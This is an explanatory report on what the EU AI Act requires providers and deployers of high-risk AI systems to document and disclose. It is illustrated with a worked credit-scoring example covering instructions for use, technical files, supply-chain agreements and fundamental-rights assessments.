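# Transparency documentation for high-risk AI: what providers and deployers must supply, and whether model cards and feature attributions are enough

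## The rules, the parties and a credit-scoring example

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes stricter duties on systems that pose more risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, adds disclosure duties for chatbots and AI-generated content, and leaves most other systems unregulated. Many of the requirements for high-risk systems concern documentation. The company that supplies the system must write a technical file for the authorities and instructions for its customers, who must keep certain records and inform certain people.

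These documents matter because the organisation that uses an AI system often did not build it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model did not choose the training data, and it cannot tell from a score how often the model errs or for which applicants. It has to rely on what the supplier documents and what it can find out by testing.

Suppliers now often offer two kinds of model description to show compliance with the Act, both of which engineers used before it. A model card is a short structured report on a trained model's intended use, performance, data and limits. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. Whether either is enough depends on what the law requires, from whom, and from when.

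### The example

Suppose a software vendor sells a bank a system that predicts the probability that a loan applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The bank refuses any applicant whose score is 0.20 or above. Two yes/no inputs matter: whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past, and whether the applicant has held the current job for only a short time. Loan officers at the bank can overrule the system. The vendor, the bank and the system are invented, and the possible scores are these:

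| Missed payment | Short employment | Predicted probability of default | Outcome at the 0.20 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | Accept |
| Yes | No | 0.15 | Accept |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 0.50 | Refuse |

A missed payment alone adds 0.10 to the score, and short employment alone adds 0.05. An applicant with both scores 0.50, but would score 0.20 if the two effects simply added up. A missed payment therefore raises the score by 0.10 for an applicant with a long-held job and by 0.40 for one with a new job. This example has only one such interaction, so a reader can check it by hand, whereas commercial models can have hundreds of inputs and many interactions.

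### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6 of the Act contains two routes to high-risk status, one of which is through product safety law. According to *Article 6* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a system is high-risk under this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

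In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's documentation duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equally protective product law allows it to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15. These include Article 13, on instructions for use, so the supplier of an AI medical device may have fewer duties under the Act than the supplier of a credit scorer.

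The other route to high-risk classification is a list of uses. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Credit scoring falls under essential services. Point 5(b), quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, covers systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. A model that scores only companies falls outside that wording.

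A listed use is not always the end of the matter. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment; or
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

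The vendor in the example can't rely on the last of these by arguing that the score only prepares a decision for loan officers, who can overrule it, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The definition covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate, among other things, a person's economic situation. Glacis, a compliance firm, calls the classification of credit scoring as high-risk automatic. This is right for a system that scores individuals from their personal data, but it depends on the profiling rule as well as the list.

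A provider that relies on the exemption to treat its system as not high-risk must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to the authorities on request.

### Providers, deployers and affected persons

The Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then uses its own name or brand to place the system on the market or put it into service. It makes no difference whether the provider charges for the system. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officers are neither, since they act for the bank. A bank that built a scoring model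 for its own use would be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for own use.

The loan applicant is an affected person, meaning someone about whom a deployer makes a decision with the system's help. Article 3 does not define the term, although it uses "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy.

Two more definitions matter later. The instructions for use are the information a provider gives the deployer about, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider specifies it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's own statements, including those in brochures, therefore determine what counts as proper use. If a vendor's instructions mention only consumer loans but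 its brochure recommends the system for mortgages, the vendor will struggle to argue that mortgages were outside the intended purpose.

A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen. The bank would become the provider if it put its own name on the vendor's high-risk system, although the Act allows the two to allocate the duties differently by contract. It would also become the provider if it made a "substantial modification" to the system, or if it took a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, and changed its purpose to scoring loan applicants.

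Substantial modification is the hard case. It means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the requirements), and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the model on the bank's own customers could well qualify. Lowering the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.15 is less clear. The bank would start to refuse applicants whose only mark is a missed payment. It would remain a deployer if the vendor had assessed a range of cut-offs and left the choice to the bank. If the vendor had assessed the system only at 0.20, the bank would need legal advice on whether it had become the provider, because it may then have to write the documentation itself.

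When the provider role passes to the bank, the vendor is no longer the provider of that system but must still help the bank. Since July 2026 the text has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A vendor is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A bank that still builds a credit scorer on a chatbot with that restriction must produce all the provider's documentation and cannot use this rule to obtain the vendor's files.

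### When the duties apply, and what a breach costs

The high-risk duties are not yet binding. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It said this was because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same two new dates.

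The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is sold. If the vendor sells its credit scorer to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged system to other banks in 2029 without writing any of the documents the Act requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. Systems for private banks have no such deadline, so a provider with an old, stable model has an incentive to leave it unchanged. The credit-scoring example in this section assumes a system first sold after 2 December 2027.

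The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99*). A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The Omnibus extended this treatment to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. A small mid-cap vendor with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

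The fine applies to breaches of a list of articles, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces as amended. The list covers Article 13 indirectly, through Article 16, which makes the provider responsible for meeting all the requirements for high-risk systems. It also includes the deployer's main duties, in Article 26, and the Omnibus added the duties to share information under Article 25. It does not include Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. A penalty for skipping that assessment would normally have to come from national law, since member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act.

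### Article 50 and the state of the guidelines

The delay left Article 50 almost unchanged. The Act files this article under "transparency obligations", so it is easy to confuse with the duties described above. Article 50 deals mainly with chatbots and synthetic content. People should know when they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated images, audio, video and text should carry a mark. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Only providers of synthetic-content generators already on the market by then were given more time, until 2 December 2026, to add the marks.

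Article 50 covers telling the public that AI is present, while Article 13 covers telling professional users how to interpret a system's output and use it properly. A system can therefore comply fully with one article and fail the other. The credit scorer shows a score to a loan officer, so Article 50 adds nothing to the vendor's duties unless the bank also gives its applicants a chatbot to use.

The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk, and released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that more than 110 businesses in the EU had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. The consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission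 intends to adopt a final text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance firm Secure Privacy. In September, the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to a draft.

Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them would need well-reasoned documentation. This matters little for credit scoring, because the list and the profiling rule already determine its classification.

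The vendor would benefit more from guidelines on the requirements themselves, which could clarify how much detail Article 13 demands. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says these will come "in the future". The Omnibus confirmed the Commission's task of writing guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but set no deadline. It did set dates for narrower guidance: 1 August 2027 for overlaps with product law, and 2 September 2027 for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale.

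The Commission published guidelines on transparency on 20 July 2026, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. They concern Article 50, so they are the wrong document for a vendor seeking help with its instructions for use.

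## What providers must write for authorities and for deployers

The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation for authorities and, for deployers, instructions for use. The technical documentation explains how the provider built and tested the system and why it complies with the Act. The credit-scoring vendor must have both documents ready when it first sells the system, but the bank will normally see only the instructions.

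### Two documents for two readers

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Its readers are national authorities and notified bodies, which are outside organisations that assess some products before sale. According to the European Union's Omnibus, biometric systems are the only listed use that currently involves a notified body. The credit-scoring vendor therefore assesses its own compliance, and nobody outside the company might read the file unless an authority requests it.

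The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine points that the file must cover, as far as they apply to the system:

1. a general description, including the purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions for use;
2. the development process, including design choices, training data, tests and cybersecurity;
3. how the system performs and how people can monitor and control it;
4. why the chosen performance metrics suit the system;
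5. the provider's risk management system;
6. changes the provider has made to the system over its life;
7. the harmonised standards the provider applied, or what it did instead;
8. the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider declares that the system complies;
9. the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Point 2 is the most demanding. The vendor would have to explain why it chose its two inputs, what it assumed about applicants, where its past loan data came from and how it cleaned them. It would also have to include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The bank, as a deployer, has no right to any of this.

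Because the file contains a copy of the instructions, an authority, unlike the bank, can compare what the vendor told the bank with what the vendor's own tests found. This matters most for accuracy among particular groups of people. Annex IV includes that information without a separate condition, but Article 13 requires it in the instructions only "when appropriate". A vendor could therefore give the authorities a figure that it leaves out of the instructions.

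| | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 11 and Annex IV | Article 13 |
| Readers | National authorities and notified bodies | Deployers |
| Purpose | To show that the system complies | To let deployers interpret outputs and use the system properly |
| Detail | Design decisions, origin of data, signed test reports | What a deployer needs in order to use the system |
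| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Every customer receives them, and most are public |
| Retention | Ten years | No separate period, but the file contains a copy |

The file can contain trade secrets, which Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect. A national body that enforces fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can also obtain documentation it needs for its work. Since the Omnibus, it has to do so through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale.

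The instructions are much less private than the file, because providers of most listed systems, including credit scorers, must upload them to the EU's public database. A vendor that wants to hide a weakness from competitors therefore has a reason to describe it fully in the file but only briefly in the instructions.

Providers must keep the file for ten years, according to Openlayer, which sells AI testing software. Under Article 18, the ten years start when the system goes on the market. The provider of a credit scorer first sold in January 2028 must therefore keep the file until January 2038, even if it withdraws the system in 2030.

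Small and medium-sized firms may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps. The Commission must write a form for this purpose, which firms choosing the option must use and notified bodies must accept. The Act sets no deadline for the form, and the Commission does not appear to have published it yet. The option covers only the technical file, so a small vendor owes the bank the same instructions as a large one.

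### A system that deployers can interpret

The Omnibus did not change Article 13. The article's first paragraph concerns the system itself rather than any document. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*).

The vendor can't meet this duty through documentation alone. Suppose the credit scorer displayed only "accept" or "refuse". A loan officer could not tell an accepted applicant with a score of 0.15, close to the cut-off, from one with a score of 0.05. A manual could not supply each applicant's score, so the vendor would have to change the screen to show it.

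The Act requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency rather than a fixed level, and ties this to the other duties of providers and deployers. The bank, for example, must assign people to oversee the system. If loan officers can't understand a score well enough to judge when to overrule it, the system is not transparent enough, even if its manual is good. A model with complicated internal workings could still meet the requirement if the officers can interpret its scores.

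### What the instructions must contain

Article 13(3) sets out the minimum content of the instructions in six points, (a) to (f). Point (b) has seven sub-items, which makes twelve items in all. To write them, the vendor needs test results. Suppose it tested the system on 10,000 past loans, and the default rates matched the scores exactly:

| Missed payment | Short employment | Score | Applicants | Defaulted |
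|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | 6,000 | 300 |
| Yes | No | 0.15 | 1,500 | 225 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 500 | 250 |
| **Total** | | | **10,000** | **975** |

At the 0.20 cut-off, the system would have refused the 500 applicants with both marks against them, half of whom repaid. The vendor could then write instructions along these lines:

| Item | What it requires | Condition | A line the vendor might write |
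|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Name and contact details of the provider, and of its EU representative if it has one | None | "The provider is Example Scoring Ltd, 1 Main Street, Dublin." |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None | "The system estimates the probability that a person applying for a consumer loan of up to €20,000 will default within two years." |
| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | None | "In tests on 10,000 loans, the system refused 250 of the 975 defaulters and 250 people who repaid. Expect more errors in a recession." |
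| (b)(iii) | Circumstances in which use or foreseeable misuse could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | None | "Do not use the score to set interest rates, as this could discriminate against young applicants." |
| (b)(iv) | Features of the system that help to explain its output | "Where applicable" | "Next to each score, the screen shows how much each input contributed." |
| (b)(v) | Performance for particular people or groups | "When appropriate" | "Among people who repaid, the system refused 12% of those under 25 and 2% of those aged 25 or over." |
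| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the data sets used | "When appropriate" | "A missed payment is one that was more than 30 days late." |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | "Where applicable" | "A score of 0.15 means that about 15 in 100 applicants with the same inputs default." |
| (c) | Changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at its initial assessment | "If any" | "The bank may set the cut-off anywhere from 0.12 to 0.30. The annex gives the error rates." |
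| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | None | "Loan officers can overrule any score from the decision screen." |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | None | "We will support this version until December 2032 and update it every three months." |
| (f) | How deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs | "Where relevant" | "The system logs every score, and the bank can export the log at any time." |

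Six of the twelve items are unconditional: (a), (b)(i), (b)(ii), (b)(iii), (d) and (e). The other six apply only under the condition shown.

The risks in (b)(iii), the groups in (b)(v) and the data in (b)(vi) all depend on the system's intended purpose. If the vendor wrote only that the system "supports lending decisions", the bank would not know whether the test results covered mortgages. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the intended purpose is also central to deciding whether a system is high-risk.

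The provider must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. In the test, the credit scorer was right about 9,025 of the 10,000 applicants, or 90%. A system that accepted everyone would also have been right about 9,025, since only 975 defaulted. The provider could therefore truthfully claim 90% accuracy without giving the bank a reason to buy the system. The bank learns more from the number of defaulters the system refused and the number of good customers it turned away.

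The same item covers cybersecurity and robustness, meaning how well the system copes with errors and faults. A system that complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but its instructions must still state the level of cybersecurity deployers can expect.

Item (b)(iii) extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* reproduces, covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a bank that has a default probability for every applicant will be tempted to use it to set interest rates. The vendor must warn of the risks of doing so, even though the system's stated purpose does not include pricing.

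This item is worded slightly differently from the one on accuracy. The vendor must disclose "known or foreseeable" circumstances that could create risks to people, but "known and foreseeable" circumstances that could affect accuracy. Read literally, only the first duty includes dangers that nobody has yet observed. The drafters may not have intended this difference.

Items (b)(iv) and (b)(vii) are easy to confuse. Item (b)(iv) covers features of the system, such as a display of each input's contribution, while (b)(vii) covers guidance to the reader, such as what a score of 0.15 means. A provider could give good guidance for a system with no explanatory features, although lawyers disagree about whether "where applicable" allows a provider to leave such features out.

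The figures for young applicants come from the same 10,000 loans. Suppose the system had refused 100 of the 830 applicants under 25 who repaid, or 12%, and 150 of the 8,195 older applicants who repaid, or 2%. The vendor can calculate these rates because loan applications include a date of birth. They rarely include ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as sensitive. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added in place of an earlier provision, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not work and they follow strict safeguards. A vendor therefore can't assume that data protection law prevents it from testing for ethnic bias.

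The word "or" in item (b)(vi) may create a loophole. A provider must supply specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the data used for training, validation and testing. Read literally, this lets the vendor describe its training data without ever defining a missed payment. If the bank then counted payments as missed after 5 days, and the vendor's data had used 30, some applicants would get the wrong score and nobody would notice. The vendor would be unwise to rely on this reading, because Article 13(2) also requires the information to be complete.

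If the vendor states the range of cut-offs it assessed under item (c), that can keep the bank from accidentally becoming the provider when it moves the cut-off. Listing the range takes the vendor little effort, even if a setting the bank controls is arguably not a "change" to the system. Item (c) also covers the effect on performance, which is large here. At a cut-off of 0.15, the system would refuse 475 of the 975 defaulters, up from 250, but also 1,525 people who repaid, up from 250.

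The last three items concern the system's daily operation. Item (d) covers the oversight measures that Article 14 requires so that people can monitor the system and intervene. The bank learns from (e) how long it can rely on the vendor for updates, and from (f) how to obtain the records it may need to investigate a complaint.

In practice, the provider is the first to decide whether a conditional item applies, and Article 13 does not require it to explain an omission to the deployer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for developers of recruitment systems, developed with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions prompt the provider to state when it considers an item not appropriate, so a deployer could tell a deliberate omission from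 an oversight.

### Concise and complete at once

Article 13(2) sets seven tests of quality for the instructions, which may be in digital or another format. The Act does not define the seven words, but a natural reading is:

- concise: no longer than deployers need;
- complete: nothing important is missing;
- correct: the content matches the test results and the current version;
- clear: each statement has one meaning;
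- relevant: the content bears on how deployers use the system;
- accessible: deployers can find and open it;
- comprehensible: the people who have to use it can understand it.

The first two tests conflict. Suppose the vendor reported three error rates for ten groups of applicants at five possible cut-offs. The bank would receive 150 numbers, and few loan officers would read them. If the vendor instead reported one overall error rate at a cut-off of 0.20, the instructions would be short, but they would omit the difference between young and old applicants and the jump from 250 to 1,525 wrongly refused applicants at a cut-off of 0.15.

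Providers can't leave out an unconditional item to be concise, because Article 13(3) sets a minimum. They can only adjust how much detail they give under each item. Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, indicates that in doing so they should consider the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the deployers they are targeting, and add examples where appropriate.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that instructions for use are familiar from EU product safety law. A lawnmower manual can address one person, who both owns and operates the machine. Instructions for a bank are harder to write because they have several kinds of reader. Loan officers need to know when to doubt a score, the risk department wants the full error tables, and IT staff need the hardware requirements.

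The vendor could write a short guide for loan officers and link it to detailed annexes for the others. This would probably satisfy both tests, as long as the guide itself included every warning that should change a decision. If the vendor mentioned the 12% figure only on page 60 of an annex, the instructions might be complete, but the officers who refuse young applicants probably wouldn't see it.

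### Information from the provider's own suppliers

A provider can only document what it knows, and it may have bought parts of its system from others. Suppose the credit-scoring vendor uses another company's language model to read applicants' bank statements and detect missed payments. If the model misreads the statement of an applicant with a new job, the score could rise from 0.10 to 0.50. The vendor has to state the accuracy of the whole system, so it needs to know how often the model makes such errors. It also needs to know when the supplier plans to replace the model, because its test results may not hold for the new one.

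Article 25(4), in the European Commission's edition of the amended text, requires the provider and such a supplier to make a written agreement. Based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The duty covers suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and since July 2026 the text has also named AI models. Suppliers that publish their products under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the product is a general-purpose model.

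Article 53 separately requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models standard documentation on topics such as the tasks a model can perform, its acceptable uses and the data used to develop it. This documentation need not include an error rate for reading bank statements, so the vendor would have to measure that itself or obtain it through the agreement.

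Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from supplying the standard documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they are not exempt from the agreement under Article 25(4). A vendor that downloads such a model from a website may struggle to find anyone to sign that agreement.

Punzi and colleagues examined a similar case, in which a company builds a recruitment system on another firm's language model. The company remains responsible for compliance, but the model's developer may keep the necessary information secret. Even with an open-source model, it can be impossible to tell why the model produced a given result. They warn that the employer using the system may then struggle to oversee it. They base this conclusion on legal analysis and work with one bank, and leave empirical testing to future research.

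Longer supply chains make the problem worse. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers a provider that buys a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, from a company that uses another company's model. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and each supplier. But the provider may have no contract with the model's developer and may not know who it is. The developer may also not know that its model is part of a high-risk system.

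Schnurr recommends instead that information pass along the chain, with each company obtaining what it needs from its direct supplier. The duty under Article 25(4) would bind only suppliers that have a contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This is more practical than asking a small vendor to track down every company upstream. But Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) hardly addresses dealings further up the chain. If the chatbot company's contract with the model's developer didn't secure the necessary information, the provider might have no way to get it. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which could themselves be suppliers under this rule.

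Suppliers do not have to answer every question. On Schnurr's reading, a provider's request is legitimate only if it needs the information to meet a specific duty under the Act, and it can ask for more detail about components that affect the system's risks more. The credit-scoring vendor could insist on error rates for the model that reads bank statements, but could hardly demand similar detail from the company that supplies its fonts.

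Trade secrets are a further obstacle. Article 25(5) protects them, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, not to the agreements with suppliers in paragraph 4. Recital 88 extends the protection to suppliers, but a recital is not binding in itself. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could show their most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party rather than to the provider. He concedes that the Act currently provides no stand-alone legal basis for either option.

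The AI Office, the Commission's body for implementing the Act, may publish voluntary model contract terms. Until it does, a small vendor has to negotiate with a large model developer on its own. The vendor has some leverage because both sides could be fined.

### How much of Article 13 concerns explanations

Most of Article 13 is not about explaining outputs. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements. Four raters judged whether each addressed a risk specific to AI, a management process or a document. Of the 16 requirements in Article 13, they classed 2 as addressing AI-specific risks and the other 14 as documentation. The total is higher than the twelve listed in Article 13(3) because the paper also counts requirements outside that list.

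Two of the twelve items in the list are about explaining or interpreting outputs: (b)(iv), on explanatory features, and (b)(vii), on guidance for interpreting the output. Both apply only "where applicable". Item (d) is partly about interpretation, because the oversight measures include technical aids for that purpose, and it has no such condition. The other nine items range from the provider's address to the system's logs, and a vendor that explained every score perfectly would still have to give the bank all nine, along with most of item (d).

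## What deployers must record, check and tell people

As a deployer, the bank has its own duties under the AI Act. Article 26 governs how it uses and monitors the credit scorer and whom it must inform. Article 27 requires it to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and Article 86 entitles some refused applicants to an explanation. The bank needs information from the vendor to meet most of these duties, but to explain a decision it also needs facts that only it has.

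### Using and monitoring the system

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. For example, if a credit scorer's instructions cover consumer loans of up to €20,000, a bank could set its software to block the scorer for larger loans, so loan officers don't have to remember the limit.

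The bank must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can organise this work as it likes, provided it implements the oversight measures the vendor specified. A loan officer who understands the scores but needs a manager's approval for every override may lack the necessary authority.

Deployers must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but only to the extent that they control the data. The bank controls what its staff copy from application forms, but it may have little control over payment records that the vendor's software retrieves directly from a credit bureau.

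Once the system is running, the bank's reporting duties depend on what it finds:

- **In normal use**, it monitors the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, sends its findings to the vendor.
- **If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights**, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
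- **If it identifies a serious incident**, it must immediately inform the vendor, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. For a credit scorer, this could be a breach of anti-discrimination law.

A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty. This rule refers only to monitoring, so the institution probably still has to suspend a dangerous system and report incidents.

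Suppose the vendor says that 15 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.15 default, but 240 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers with that score default. The score understates the risk, and the bank should tell the vendor. The bank can't easily check the score of 0.50 in the same way, because it refuses nearly everyone with that score and so rarely learns whether they would have repaid.

To make such comparisons, the bank needs the system's logs. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Six months would be too short for a system that predicts default within two years. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Data protection law may limit how long they can keep the logs.

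### Informing workers and applicants

An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them at the workplace. The credit scorer assesses applicants rather than staff, so this duty probably doesn't apply. It would apply if the bank used a system to rank employees for promotion.

Under Article 26, a deployer must tell people when it uses a system on the Annex III list to make or help make decisions about them. The bank therefore has to inform every applicant, including those it accepts, even though loan officers can overrule the score. The article requires the bank to disclose only that it uses the system, not how the system reached a result.

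Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities, and police forces that use biometric identification on recorded footage have further duties, including annual reports.

### When the vendor's information is missing

Each duty depends on a different part of the vendor's information:

| The bank's duty | What it needs from the vendor | What it can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | The intended purpose and any limits on use | Get written confirmation that the planned use is covered, or avoid that use |
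| Assign competent overseers | The oversight measures and guidance on interpreting scores | Train officers on past cases, and postpone use if they still can't judge the scores |
| Ensure suitable input data | Definitions of the inputs and the population the system is meant for | Ask how the vendor defined each input, and test whether other definitions change the score |
| Monitor and report | Accuracy figures and the conditions that could affect them | Score past loans with known outcomes to create its own baseline |
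| Keep logs | How to collect, store and interpret them | Record the inputs, score and final decision in its own loan software |
| Inform workers | Whether the system is meant to assess staff | Examine its own planned use |
| Inform applicants | Whether the system is high-risk | Check the Annex III list itself |
| Assess data protection risks | The Article 13 information as a whole | Use its own tests and record what remains unknown |

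The last row refers to the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Article 26 requires deployers to use the vendor's information in this assessment where applicable.

Testing can't fill every gap. The bank could run the scorer on 2,000 of its past loans, but those went only to people it approved, so the results would not show how the scorer treats applicants the bank used to turn away. The bank also could not learn from testing where the vendor got its training data.

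Article 26 makes no exception for a deployer given poor instructions, and it gives the deployer no express right to demand better ones. The bank therefore has the most leverage before it signs the contract. If the vendor will process applicants' data on the bank's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract between them anyway. The training text *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, recommends using such contracts to secure the information the customer needs for its own compliance.

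After the purchase, the bank can ask the vendor to correct the instructions or can stop using the system. It can also complain to the market surveillance authority. According to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, any natural or legal person, including a company, can complain if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act.

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes that deployers regularly tell providers about new risks and changes in their data, and that providers add what they learn to the instructions for all customers. If one bank found that the scorer failed during a recession, the vendor's other customers would find out too. The Act already requires deployers to send providers some of this information, but Article 26 does not require providers to pass it on to other deployers.

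### Assessing the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 applies to fewer deployers than Article 26. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text, which covers:

- bodies governed by public law, and private entities that provide public services, when they use a system on the Annex III list other than one for critical infrastructure;
- any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance.

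A private bank with a credit scorer must therefore carry out the assessment. A private retailer that uses AI to choose staff does not have to, although hiring systems are also high-risk. The assessment has six parts:

| Part | What the bank would describe | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | How the score fits into its lending procedure | The intended purpose |
| (b) Time and frequency | Use on every application for the next three years | Nothing, apart from the system's expected lifetime |
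| (c) People affected | Applicants, including young people and recent immigrants with short job histories | The population the system is meant for |
| (d) Risks of harm | Wrongful refusals, especially of applicants under 25 | Known risks and error rates by group |
| (e) Human oversight | Who reviews scores and who can overrule them | The oversight measures in the instructions |
| (f) Response | How it would correct harm, handle complaints and assign responsibility | Nothing |

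Parts (d) and (e) explicitly refer to the vendor's information. If the vendor left out its error rates by age, the bank could calculate similar rates from its own past loans and the borrowers' dates of birth.

Testing for ethnic bias is harder. In July 2026 the European Union gave deployers of high-risk systems the same limited permission that providers have to use sensitive data for such tests, but it does not require deployers to run them.

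The bank must complete the assessment before it first uses the system and update it when any part changes. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This could save work, but a provider that sells to 50 banks can't describe each bank's complaints procedure. If the data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the bank may refer to it or copy the relevant part.

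The bank must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a questionnaire template from the AI Office. The law firm activeMind.legal says this template is still in development.

### Registration by public bodies

Public authorities and EU institutions must register their use of listed high-risk systems in the EU database. They must also check whether the system itself is registered there. If it isn't, Article 26 forbids them to use it and requires them to inform the provider or distributor.

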